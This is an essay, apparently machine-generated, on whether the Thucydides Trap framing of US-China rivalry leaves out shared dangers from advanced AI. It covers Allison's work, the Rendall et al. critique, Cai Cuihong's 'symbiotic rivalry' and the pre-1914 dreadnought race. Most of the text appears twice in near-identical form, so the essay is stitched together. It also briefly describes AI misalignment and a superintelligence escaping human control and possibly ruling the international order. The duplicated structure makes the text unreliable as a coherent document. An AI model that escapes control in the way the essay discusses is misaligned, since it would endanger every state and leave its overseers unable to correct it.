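# Advanced AI as a danger common to all states, and what the Thucydides Trap leaves out

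## What does the Thucydides Trap say, and does it leave out shared dangers?

The Thucydides Trap is a term in international relations for the heightened risk of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison coined it in the early 2010s, and his 2017 book *Destined for War* made it a standard way of talking about the United States and China. It is named after the Athenian historian Thucydides, who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made the war between them in the fifth century BC inevitable. Writers on artificial intelligence have since adopted the term because the United States and China are the two leading developers of AI and each worries that the other will pull ahead. Some scholars think old rivalries are a poor guide to this one. An advanced AI system might harm every country, including the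 one that built it, and a theory about one power overtaking another doesn't obviously account for a danger they share.

*The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Allison's 2020 chapter for the Aspen Strategy Group, a forum of American foreign policy figures, traces the danger of war to material reality, psychology and politics. The material part is that China has grown and is encroaching on positions that Americans regard as their own. Allison puts the American share of world output at half in 1950, a quarter in 1991 and a seventh by the time of writing. The psychological part is that this shift makes the ruling power fearful and the rising one arrogant, so each takes the other's moves as hostile. The political part is that no politician can safely look softer on national security than a competitor for office. Under these conditions, an incident that governments would normally manage, such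 as the assassination of an archduke in 1914, can set off reactions that draw both sides into a war even if neither wants one. Allison suggests Taiwan could be a modern equivalent.

The evidence is a case file from Allison's project at Harvard, which lists sixteen episodes from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve ended in war. Allison also cares about the other four, three of them from the twentieth century. Harvard's Belfer Center, which houses the project, holds that in these four "imaginative statecraft averted war". The Aspen chapter picks out two of them as instructive. One is Britain's acceptance of American growth around 1900, when the British learned to distinguish their vital interests from those that were merely vested. The other is the Cold War, in which two states that each hoped to defeat the other still found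 ways to limit their competition.

The Thucydides Trap resembles an older idea, power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958. Organski pictured the world as a hierarchy whose rules suit the dominant state and its friends. In his theory, war is most likely when a challenger nears the dominant state's strength and is also dissatisfied with the rules. This contradicts the common belief that an even balance of power keeps the peace. A much weaker challenger could not expect to win, and a contented one has little to fight about. Power-transition theorists usually cite such contentment to explain why the United States overtook Britain without a war. Allison puts less weight on the challenger's grievances and more on the ruling power's fear, but both accounts focus on the power of one state compared with that of another.

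That way of counting goes with two other ideas, relative gains and the security dilemma. A state that thinks in relative gains measures how far it moves ahead of or behind its rival, rather than how much better off it is. If one economy grows by 3 percent and the other by 6, both countries are richer, but a government that thinks this way will regard the slower one as having lost ground. The security dilemma arises between states that arm only to protect themselves. No government can be sure what another intends, so a step that makes one state feel safer makes its rival feel less safe. The rival responds, and both can end up with more weapons without being any safer.

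Many objections to the Trap have nothing to do with AI. Some critics dispute how it reads the historical cases. The political scientist Joseph Nye, a Harvard colleague of Allison's, pointed out that the First World War also grew out of German fear of Russia and Austrian fear of Slavic nationalism. The historian Arthur Waldron noted that in 1904 Japan, the rising power, attacked established Russia. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think that several of the wars fit a different pattern, in which a state lashes out because its rise has stalled. Allison says that his cases are not a database for statistical analysis, so twelve wars in sixteen cases do not imply a 75 percent chance of another. Other critics find the argument fatalistic, a reading that the title *Destined for War* invites. Allison calls this the most frequent misreading of the book and says that its purpose is to prevent the future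 it describes. Others distrust the phrase because Chinese state media use it to present relations between the United States and China in a way that suits Beijing. Xi Jinping, China's leader, also uses it often. The Harvard Kennedy School reports that in October 2023 he told the American senator Chuck Schumer that the Trap "is not inevitable". He used the phrase again in May and September 2026.

### The objection from AI

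The objection that does concern AI is about systems more capable than most in use today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without malice, because developers train a system by rewarding its behaviour, and quite different goals can produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. A danger is a shared hazard if it falls on all states, whichever of them builds the technology, and a private hazard if it falls only on the builder, as when a warship's magazine explodes in its home port.

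Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in a contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence. A state might lose the contest. The contest might cause a war by automating more military decisions, making the balance of power harder to judge and increasing fears that it was about to shift. Or people might lose control of the technology, in which case neither state would have won. Scholars of arms races have long known about the first two dangers. Rendall and colleagues explain what is new about the third in terms of anarchy, their discipline's word for an international system with no authority above the states. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could turn that anarchy into a hierarchy with itself at the top. But if the superintelligence escapes human control, "it might itself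 become the hierarch", and they call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete".

As an argument against the Thucydides framing, the critique has three premises:

1. The framing counts AI only as a source of relative power, so that a lead in AI moves one state up and the other down.
2. Advanced AI also endangers its builder and bystanders, because the harm from a misaligned system or a serious accident need not stop at a border.
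3. A framing that counts the power and omits the danger misreads the incentives. It overstates what a state gains by hurrying and overlooks what both would gain if neither hurried.

Rendall and colleagues support the premise about incentives by arguing that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. States that care above all about being first will therefore give less time and money to alignment work. They will also keep more secrets, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and the two countries with the most to offer each other in safety research will find it harder to cooperate. The least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone, so caution by one state does not solve the problem. Rendall and colleagues think that even someone who believes the concern about loss of control is probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore it.

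They argue against the belief that a race to superintelligence is inevitable and that the United States had better win it, not against the Thucydides Trap itself. At the end, they quote Allison as a proponent of that belief, saying that AI is at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen" and that the United States "can compete—and win". Using their argument against the Trap goes slightly beyond what they claim.

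Policy writers have made the same complaint. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an August essay from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), takes issue with President Donald Trump's statements that America must be "the No 1 superpower in artificial intelligence" and that whoever wins the race will probably win outright. The essay grants that talk of a zero-sum race may be politically useful but calls it concerning because the technology's risks are so extreme. Trump was reasoning purely from relative gains, but it is less clear whether the complaint holds against Allison.

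### What Allison has written about shared dangers

Allison discusses shared dangers in most of what he has published on China. According to a 2017 Asia Times review, *Destined for War* names four "mega threats" on which Washington and Beijing will have to work together: nuclear war between the two countries; the spread of nuclear weapons to many more states and to terrorists (Allison's "nuclear anarchy"); terrorism, including with biological weapons; and climate change.

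Allison returns to the theme in the Aspen chapter, imagining a strategist from Mars who sorts the two countries' vital interests into those that conflict and those that converge. For the second group, he asks whether their nuclear arsenals have created a condition of mutual assured destruction that neither can escape, whether the greenhouse gases of each could make the planet uninhabitable for the citizens of both, and whether the two largest economies depend on each other to keep recessions from becoming depressions. He calls the countries "inseparable, if sometimes insufferable, Siamese twins" and wonders whether they might revive an arrangement from 1005, when China's Song dynasty and its northern neighbour, the Liao, agreed to compete in some matters and cooperate in others.

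AI is not among the questions. The chapter mentions it twice elsewhere, once in a list of Chinese military developments, next to drone swarms and hypersonic weapons, and once among the industries in which Beijing hopes to lead. This chapter alone would fully support the premise that Allison's framing counts AI only as a source of relative power.

A longer essay from the same month makes that harder to maintain. Allison (2020), in *The Clash of AI Superpowers*, worked with a technology executive who had asked to remain anonymous; a reissue in August credited the essay to Allison and Schmidt (2020), Eric Schmidt being a former chief executive of Google. Most of The National Interest's online text, which bears the title *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, is an alarm about Chinese progress. It contains comparisons of patents, payments, face recognition and supercomputers, a forecast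 that China would catch up in about five years and then pass the United States quickly, and advice on how America could still win. Partway through, however, the authors admit to five questions that leave them uneasy:

- Could machines a thousand times smarter than people bring about the catastrophes of science fiction? They are sceptical, but add that they have watched the line between science fiction and fact erode faster than they expected.
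- Could AI, left to itself, drift by small deviations into disaster? They take this worry from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state.
- Should the two countries explore developing military AI jointly, much as Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war in 1945, considered sharing the atomic bomb with the Soviet Union?
- Will the competition reach a stable plateau, as the nuclear one did once each side could destroy the other? They could not identify one.
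- Do the two countries have shared interests that neither has yet recognised?

Their last recommendation addresses shared interests. They write that in some matters neither country can protect its vital interests without the other's help. Their main example is the climate, and they suspect "there may be an analog" in limiting the unconstrained advance of AI. This is one hedged sentence near the end of an essay about winning, but it contains the central idea of the critique that Rendall and colleagues published six years later.

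By 2023 the hedge had gone. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, report that two years of discussion with technology leaders had persuaded them that unconstrained AI was so likely to bring catastrophe, for the United States and for the world, that governments had to act at once. They wanted restraints in place before AI became part of each country's security structure, "before machines begin to set their own objectives". Their proposals were practical ones:

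- President Joe Biden and Xi should talk privately, perhaps around a summit in San Francisco that November, about how each judged the risks and what each was doing to keep domestic companies from exporting them.
- A group of American and Chinese AI scientists should advise the two leaders, informally and without official standing.
- A national commission in the United States should propose mandatory safeguards, among them stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model.
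- In the longer run, governments should set up an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.

Kissinger and Allison also predicted the failure of Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI and Gary Marcus's proposal for a global governing body. They grouped these with the failed schemes of the 1940s because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. No great power, they wrote, has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might turn against its survival. So they recognise the shared danger but doubt that it is enough to stop a race. Someone who thinks the danger is grave and near will find their programme inadequate, but that disagreement is about remedies.

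The line about Thucydidean rivalry that Rendall and colleagues quote comes from a similar context. It appears in Allison's (2024) *The National Insecurity of AI*, a list of six lessons from an Aspen workshop. The first lesson is that no one knows how likely the gravest risks are or what to do about them, and Allison includes among those risks an AGI that could threaten human survival. The third, which contains the quoted line, is that the United States must remain the leader in AI. The fourth recommends that Washington explore arms control with Beijing, because the Cold War rivals discovered "islands of shared interests". One of Allison's examples is the electronic lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Once the United States had such locks, it wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a Soviet warhead outside Soviet control endangered Americans. Rendall and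 colleagues use the same example to argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about alignment.

Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) summarises a public event that November at which Allison again discussed both rivalry and cooperation. He warned that a lead in AGI might grow so fast that a state afraid of permanent disadvantage would strike first, a faster version of the Trap. He and Schmidt also agreed that the two countries could find common ground on keeping humans in control of weapons decisions and self-improving AI.

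### The theory and its author

Allison discusses shared dangers, and has done so for AI since at least 2020, but his theory does not include them. In the Carnegie Council interview *Can America and China Escape Thucydides Trap*, he agreed that the Trap has two variables, which he named as the changing relative power of the two parties and each party's perceptions of it. He brings in shared dangers only after completing his explanation, when he advises governments on how to avoid a war and presents these dangers as reasons for restraint.

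The fear that the Thucydides Trap includes under perceptions is fear of another state, such as Sparta's fear of Athens. The danger from advanced AI does not fit there, because a government that fears what its own laboratories may produce would not remove the cause of that fear by overtaking its rival or holding it down.

The shared dangers on Allison's lists also arise in different ways, so some are better models for AI than others. A nuclear war between the United States and China would result from falling into the Trap, so the theory already accounts for it. Nuclear terrorism would come from third parties. Climate change is the closest match, because each country contributes to it in peacetime for its own benefit and would do so even if the two were on excellent terms. The 2020 essay's comparison with the climate is therefore a good one, though imperfect. Greenhouse gases are a by-product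 of growth, and a country can in principle grow without emitting them. With advanced AI, the capability that governments want is the same one that might escape their control, and it is unclear how far anyone can separate the benefit from the danger.

A defender of the Trap can reasonably reply that a theory need not cover everything. Allison set out to explain why rising and ruling powers so often fight. The omission does limited harm to that explanation, since an AI system could escape control while the two countries were at peace, and the theory would be no more wrong about war than before. The omission matters more when people use the Trap to judge how fast a country should develop AI, because loss of control is one of the risks of moving fast, and leaving it out makes speed look safer than it is. For that purpose the Trap is incomplete, as the critique alleges. How incomplete depends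 on how large the danger is and how much racing adds to it, which arguments about frameworks can't settle.

Against Allison himself I think the charge of omission mostly fails, but a better one is available.

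## What does the Thucydides Trap say, and does it leave out shared dangers?

The Thucydides Trap is the heightened risk of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison coined the term in the early 2010s, and his 2017 book *Destined for War* made it a standard way of talking about the United States and China. The name comes from the Athenian historian Thucydides, who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made their war in the fifth century BC inevitable. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the term because the United States and China are the two leading developers of AI and each worries that the other will pull ahead. Some scholars think old rivalries are a poor guide here. An advanced AI system might harm every country, including the one that built it, and a theory about one power overtaking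 another has no obvious place for such a danger.

Allison's *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, a 2020 chapter for a forum of American foreign policy figures called the Aspen Strategy Group, traces the danger of war to material reality, psychology and politics. The material part is that China has grown and is encroaching on positions that Americans regard as their own. Allison puts the American share of world output at half in 1950, a quarter in 1991 and a seventh by the time of writing. The psychological part is that this shift makes the ruling power fearful and success makes the rising power arrogant, so each takes the other's moves as hostile. The political part is that no politician can risk looking softer on national security than a domestic opponent. Under these conditions, neither side has to want a war. An incident that governments would normally manage, such as the assassination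 of an archduke in 1914, sets off a series of reactions that draws both in. Allison suggests Taiwan as a possible modern equivalent.

The evidence comes from Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, which identified sixteen episodes in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve ended in war. Allison also cares about the other four, three of them from the twentieth century, in which, according to the Belfer Center, "imaginative statecraft averted war". The Aspen chapter treats two of these as instructive. Around 1900, Britain accepted American growth and learned to distinguish its vital interests from merely vested ones. During the Cold War, two states that each hoped to defeat the other still found ways to limit the contest.

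The Trap resembles what scholars now call power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958. The theory contradicts the common belief that an even balance of power keeps the peace. Organski pictured the world as a hierarchy led by a dominant state, with rules that suit that state and its friends. He argued that war is most likely when a challenger nears the dominant state's strength and is dissatisfied with the rules. A much weaker challenger could not expect to win, and a contented one has little to fight about. Power-transition theorists usually say the United States overtook Britain without a war because it was content with the rules. Allison puts less weight on the challenger's grievances and more on the ruling power's fear, but both accounts focus on one state's power relative to another's.

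That way of counting goes with two other ideas, relative gains and the security dilemma. Relative gains are gains that a state measures by its position against a rival rather than by how much better off it is. If one economy grows by 3 percent and the other by 6, both countries are richer, but a government that thinks in relative gains will regard the slower one as having lost ground. The security dilemma arises even between states that arm only to protect themselves. Because no government can be sure what another intends, a step that makes one state feel safer makes its rival feel less safe. The rival responds, and both can end up with more weapons without being any safer.

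Many objections to the Trap have nothing to do with AI. Some concern its historical cases. The political scientist Joseph Nye, a Harvard colleague of Allison's, pointed out that the First World War also grew out of German fear of Russia and Austrian fear of Slavic nationalism. The historian Arthur Waldron noted that Japan, the rising power, attacked established Russia in 1904. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think that several of the wars fit a different pattern, in which a state turns aggressive because its rise has stalled. Allison says that the case file is not a database for statistical analysis, so twelve wars in sixteen cases should not be read as a 75 percent chance of another. Other critics call the Trap fatalistic, a charge that the title *Destined for War* invites. Allison calls this the most frequent misreading of the book and answers that its purpose is to prevent the future, not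 to predict it. Others distrust the phrase because Chinese state media have adopted it to present US-China relations in a way that suits Beijing. Xi Jinping, China's leader, uses it often. In October 2023, as the Harvard Kennedy School reports, he told the American senator Chuck Schumer that the Trap "is not inevitable", and Xi used the phrase again in May and September 2026.

### The objection from AI

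The objection that does concern AI is about very capable future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without malice, because developers train a system by rewarding its behaviour, and quite different goals can produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Such a danger is a shared hazard if it falls on all states, whichever of them builds the technology, and a private hazard if it falls only on the builder, as when a warship's magazine explodes in its home port.

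Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in a contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence. A state might lose the contest. The contest might lead to war by automating more military decisions, obscuring the balance of power and feeding fears that the balance was about to shift. Or people might lose control of the technology, in which case neither state would have won. The first two dangers are familiar to scholars of arms races. Rendall and colleagues explain what is new about the third by describing the international system as an anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the states. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy under its own control. But if the superintelligence escapes human control, "it might itself become the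 hierarch", and they call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete".

As an argument against the Thucydides framing, the critique has three premises:

1. The framing counts AI only as a source of relative power, so that a lead in AI moves one state up and the other down.
2. Advanced AI also endangers its builder and bystanders, because the harm from a misaligned system or a serious accident need not stop at a border.
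3. A framing that counts the power and omits the danger misreads the incentives. It overstates what a state gains by hurrying and overlooks what both would gain if neither hurried.

Rendall and colleagues argue that incentives to hurry are dangerous because it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety than to develop safe AGI. States that care most about being first will therefore spend less time and money on alignment. They will also keep more secrets, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and the two rivals will struggle to cooperate on safety research. One state's caution does not solve the problem, since the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues think it would be foolish to ignore the concern about losing control of AGI, even for someone who believes it is probably unfounded.

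They argue against the belief that a race to superintelligence is inevitable and that the United States had better win it, not against the Thucydides Trap itself. Near the end, they cite Allison as a proponent of that belief, quoting his remarks that AI is at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen" and that the United States "can compete—and win". Using their argument against the Trap goes slightly beyond what they claim.

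Policy writers now make the same complaint. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an August 2026 essay from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), takes issue with President Donald Trump for saying that America's goal must include being "the No 1 superpower in artificial intelligence" and that whoever wins that race is probably going to win outright. The essay grants that talk of a zero-sum race may be politically expedient but finds it concerning because the technology's risks are so extreme. Trump's remark reflects pure relative-gains reasoning, while Allison's position is harder to classify.

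### What Allison has written about shared dangers

Allison writes about shared dangers in much of his published work on China. A 2017 Asia Times review of *Destined for War* reports that the book names four "mega threats" on which Washington and Beijing will have to work together: nuclear war between the two countries, the spread of nuclear weapons to many more states and to terrorists (Allison's "nuclear anarchy"), terrorism, including with biological weapons, and climate change.

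Allison returns to the theme in the Aspen chapter, where he imagines a strategist from Mars listing the two countries' vital interests under two headings, those that conflict and those that converge. Under the second heading, he asks whether their nuclear arsenals have created mutual assured destruction that neither can escape, whether each country's greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable for the citizens of both, and whether the two largest economies depend on each other to keep recessions from becoming depressions. He also wonders whether the countries might revive an arrangement from 1005, when China's Song dynasty and its northern neighbour, the Liao, agreed to compete in some matters and cooperate in others.

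AI is not among the questions. The chapter mentions it only in a list of Chinese military developments, next to drone swarms and hypersonic weapons, and among the industries in which Beijing hopes to lead. If this chapter were the only evidence, the premise that the framing counts AI only as a source of relative power would be correct about Allison.

A longer essay from the same month makes that harder to maintain. Allison (2020), in *The Clash of AI Superpowers*, worked with a technology executive who had asked for anonymity; a reissue in August credited the essay to Allison and Schmidt (2020), Eric Schmidt being a former chief executive of Google. Most of The National Interest's online text, which bears the title *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, is an alarm about Chinese progress. It contains comparisons of patents, mobile payments, face recognition and supercomputers, a forecast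 that China would catch up after about five years and then quickly pass the United States, and advice on how America could still win. Partway through, however, the authors admit to five questions that leave them uneasy:

- Could machines a thousand times smarter than people bring about the catastrophes of science fiction? They are sceptical, but add that they have watched the line between science fiction and fact erode faster than they had imagined.
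- Could AI, left to itself, drift by small deviations into disaster? They take this worry from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state.
- Should the two countries explore developing military AI jointly, much as Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war in 1945, proposed sharing the atomic bomb with the Soviet Union?
- Will the competition reach a stable plateau, as the nuclear one did once each side could destroy the other? They could not identify one.
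- Do the two countries have shared interests that neither has yet recognised?

In their closing advice, they write that in some areas neither country can protect its vital interests without the other's help. Their main example is the climate, and they suspect "there may be an analog" in limiting the unconstrained advance of AI. This is one hedged sentence near the end of an essay about winning, but it contains the central idea of the critique that Rendall and colleagues published more than six years later.

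*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) no longer includes this hedge. After two years of discussion with technology leaders, Kissinger and Allison found the prospect of catastrophe from unconstrained AI, for the United States and for the world, compelling enough that governments had to act at once. They wanted restraints in place "before machines begin to set their own objectives". They said President Joe Biden and Xi should talk privately, perhaps around a summit in San Francisco that November, about how each judged the risks and how each kept domestic companies from exporting them. They also wanted an unofficial group of American and Chinese AI scientists to advise the two leaders, and a US national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model. In the longer run, they wanted governments to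 set up an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.

Kissinger and Allison also grouped Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI and Gary Marcus's proposal for a global governing body with the failed schemes of the nuclear era, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. No great power, they wrote, has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. So they acknowledge the shared danger but doubt that it is enough to stop a race. Someone who believes the danger is grave and near may think their programme does too little, but that is a disagreement about remedies.

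The line about Thucydidean rivalry that Rendall and colleagues quote has a similar context. It comes from Allison (2024), *The National Insecurity of AI*, a list of lessons from an Aspen workshop. Allison begins by admitting that no one knows how likely the gravest risks are or what to do about them, including the risk of an AGI that could threaten human survival. The quoted line comes later, where he writes that the United States must remain the leader in AI. Directly after it, he urges Washington to explore arms control with Beijing, because the Cold War rivals also discovered "islands of shared interests". One of his examples is the electronic lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Once the United States had such locks, it wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a Soviet warhead outside Soviet control was a danger to Americans. Rendall and colleagues use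 the same example to argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of superintelligence, and that each therefore has reason to share what it learns about alignment.

Allison again considered both rivalry and shared dangers at a public event that November, summarised in Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). He warned that a lead in AGI might be self-reinforcing, and that a state afraid of permanent disadvantage might then strike first. This is the dynamic the Trap describes, but faster. He and Schmidt also agreed that the two countries could find common ground on keeping people in charge of decisions about weapons and of AI systems that can improve themselves.

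### The theory and its author

Allison discusses shared dangers, and has included AI among them since at least 2020, but they are not a variable in his theory. In an interview, Carnegie Council's *Can America and China Escape Thucydides Trap*, he agreed that the Trap has two variables, which he named as the two parties' changing relative power and the perceptions that go with it. He brings in shared dangers only after completing the explanation, when he advises governments on how to avoid a war, and he uses them as reasons for restraint.

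The danger from advanced AI does not fit easily under perceptions, even though that category already includes fear. The fear in the Trap is of another state, as Sparta feared Athens. A government afraid of what its own laboratories may produce would not remove the cause of its fear by holding its rival down.

The shared dangers on Allison's lists also arise in different ways, so some are better models for AI than others. A nuclear war between the United States and China would result from falling into the Trap, so the theory already accounts for it. Nuclear terrorism would come from third parties. Climate change is the closest match, because each country contributes to it in peacetime by pursuing its own benefit, and would do so even if the two were not rivals. The match is still imperfect, because a country can in principle have economic growth without greenhouse gases. With advanced AI,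 the capability that governments want is the same one that might escape their control, and it is unclear how far anyone can separate the capability from the danger.

A defender of the Trap could reasonably reply that a theory about one thing need not cover everything. Allison set out to explain why rising and ruling powers so often fight. The omission does limited harm to that explanation, since an AI system could escape control while the two countries were at peace, and the theory would be no more wrong about war than before. The omission matters more when people use the Trap to judge how fast a country should develop AI, because leaving out the hazard makes speed look safer than it is. The critique is right that the Trap is incomplete for that purpose. How incomplete depends on how large the hazard is and how much racing adds to it, which arguments about frameworks cannot settle.

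The charge that Allison himself leaves out shared dangers mostly fails, but a related criticism is stronger. The 2024 essay covers the danger to human survival under one lesson and American leadership under another, and it doesn't discuss how the danger should affect the pursuit of the lead, such as how much of that lead would be worth giving up for a given gain in safety. Allison also holds that no one knows how likely the risks are, so he may think that nobody can calculate this tradeoff. But governments make it, at least by default, whenever they decide how fast to develop AI.

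### A Chinese answer to the Trap

In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”* (“Beyond the ‘Thucydides Trap’”), Cai Cuihong (2025), a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, asks whether AI is taking relations between great powers outside the pattern Allison described. Cai concludes that AI makes the Trap worse in some respects and weaker in others.

AI adds to the danger by letting power shift within years rather than decades. Cold War governments could count each other's warheads, but nobody can reliably measure what a rival's model can do, which makes misjudgement more likely. Each side fears that its opportunity is closing, with Americans worried about losing their lead and Chinese about remaining second for good. Because the same software has civilian and military uses, ordinary technical progress looks like rearmament. Cai illustrates the security dilemma with export controls on chips.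 The United States tightens them as a precaution, China takes this as an attempt to gain an advantage and speeds up its own research, and the faster research makes Americans more anxious.

But Cai also describes several forces that restrain conflict. The AI supply chain makes the rivals depend on each other, with chip design in the United States, the most advanced lithography machines in the Netherlands, much of the manufacturing in Taiwan and South Korea, and a huge market in China. Researchers and open-source programmers work across borders and know more about each other's abilities and motives than their governments do. Companies hold so much of the relevant power that no single state can monopolise it. Finally, some risks are too great for either country to handle alone, and Cai mentions loss of control and superintelligence as a challenge to survival that all of humanity has to face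 together. Cai proposes calling the result "symbiotic rivalry", in which states still compete hard but within a system they both need, which limits how far the competition can go.

The study is useful because it includes shared hazards in its explanation of rivalry, while Allison raises them only in his recommendations. But Cai treats the Trap as a doctrine of inevitable conflict, which Allison has always denied, so the two disagree less than the study suggests. Cai gives loss of control only a few lines, alongside disinformation and attacks on power grids, and concedes that both governments seek military advantage even while they share an interest in avoiding the worst. The argument is also interpretive. Cai cites figures that give the United States about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 percent. Such figures show who depends on whom but not whether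 dependence restrains anyone, and Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being close trading partners.

Cai ends by advising China to keep developing its own chips and models to reduce its structural dependence on others, which raises a further difficulty. American export controls push in the same direction. If both policies succeed, they will weaken the economic tie on which symbiotic rivalry largely depends, and a colder relationship would strain ties among researchers too. A shared hazard, if it is real, would remain, because a country with a fully domestic supply chain would be just as exposed to a system that escaped from another country's laboratory.

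## Whom did the dreadnought endanger?

The usual view that a dreadnought endangered the enemy alone is only partly right. Dreadnoughts were the dominant warships of the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. That race is a standard example of the Thucydides Trap, with Britain as the ruling power and Germany as the rising one. The argument that AI has made such cases a poor guide depends on the contrast between a weapon that endangers only the enemy and advanced AI, which may endanger every state.

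HMS Dreadnought, completed in 1906, was the first battleship to rely entirely on big guns. It carried ten 12-inch guns, had armour up to 11 inches thick, weighed nearly 22,000 tons fully loaded and could reach 21 knots, according to *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914*. Later battleships of the type were all called dreadnoughts. Battlecruisers had similar guns but thinner armour and more speed, and the term "capital ship" covers both types. The new design made older battleships look obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to catch up.

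### The naval race

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office from 1897, did not expect to defeat the Royal Navy. His "risk theory" held that Germany needed a fleet strong enough that Britain would find it too dangerous to fight. In a draft memo translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900), his office argued that Germany could never seriously threaten British trade, because Britain had too many ships and overseas bases. But Britain had no army that could protect the country if its home fleet were gone, so a German fleet able to take on the home fleet would deter an attack. The memo put the German battle fleet at one-third of Britain's strength under existing law and at two-thirds under the planned expansion. The historian Lawrence Sondhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that many naval strategists believed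 a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance in battle.

Britain could respond by building more ships, but according to the memo, it had so many ageing ships to replace that it could not expand its fleet as fast as Germany, and it had trouble recruiting sailors. Tirpitz's plan depended on predicting how a rival government would behave, and his prediction was wrong.

He built the fleet through a series of navy laws, which fixed its size and the age at which each ship had to be replaced. This made it hard for the Reichstag, the German parliament, to cut the programme later. The 1898 law provided for 19 battleships, and the 1900 law doubled that to 38. A 1906 law raised the number of large cruisers from 14 to 20, and a 1908 law turned these into battlecruisers, for a total of 58 capital ships. Germany would start building four a year until 1911 and two a year after that. The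 plans were public, and Hansard (1910), the record of debates in the British Parliament, contains an official summary of the fleet that German law prescribed for 1920.

Britain had no such law and voted money for ships one year at a time. The Liberal government that took office in December 1905 wanted to spend more on social programmes, and for 1908-9 it ordered only two capital ships while Germany ordered four. Then British intelligence reported that German shipyards were starting the next year's ships early. Germany was also buying unusual amounts of nickel, which was used in guns and armour. In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Commons that Germany would complete thirteen dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of nine, according to a press cable in Papers Past's *Grave Situation*. The Spectator (1909) reported a calculation by Arthur Balfour, the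 leader of the opposition, that by December 1910 Britain would have ten dreadnoughts and Germany thirteen if the Germans kept up the pace he suspected. He was right about Britain, but by the completion dates Sondhaus lists, Germany had only five.

Sondhaus found that the German yards had collected materials for two ships in advance but had begun only one early, by a month. Tirpitz did nothing to dispel the rumour until mid-March, after the British cabinet had settled its plans. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, suggested that each country let the other's naval attaché inspect its shipyards. Germany refused because Tirpitz wanted to hide the size and quality of his latest designs. Meanwhile the Conservative slogan was "we want eight, and we won't wait". The cabinet compromised on four ships at once and four more if German building required them, and in July it asked Parliament for the second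 four. Australia and New Zealand each paid for another.

The table gives the number of capital ships in each year's programme, using Sondhaus's list. It includes the Australian and New Zealand ships but not the *Blücher*, a German hybrid that the British counted as a battlecruiser.

| Programme year | Britain | Germany | Running totals | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905-6 | 4 | 0 | 4 to 0 | – |
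| 1906-7 | 3 | 2 | 7 to 2 | 3.5 |
| 1907-8 | 3 | 3 | 10 to 5 | 2.0 |
| 1908-9 | 2 | 4 | 12 to 9 | 1.3 |
| 1909-10 | 10 | 4 | 22 to 13 | 1.7 |
| 1910-11 | 5 | 4 | 27 to 17 | 1.6 |
| 1911-12 | 5 | 4 | 32 to 21 | 1.5 |
| 1912-13 | 5 | 2 | 37 to 23 | 1.6 |
| 1913-14 | 5 | 3 | 42 to 26 | 1.6 |

### Why both sides counted the ratio

The last column helps explain the panic of 1909. Britain was ahead throughout, but its lead had shrunk from 2:1 to 4:3 in a single year. Britain then deliberately kept the ratio close to 1.6. In April 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, gave up its old aim of matching the next two navies combined and adopted a target of 60 percent superiority over Germany in capital ships. Tirpitz had also defined his goal as a ratio, two German ships for every three British.

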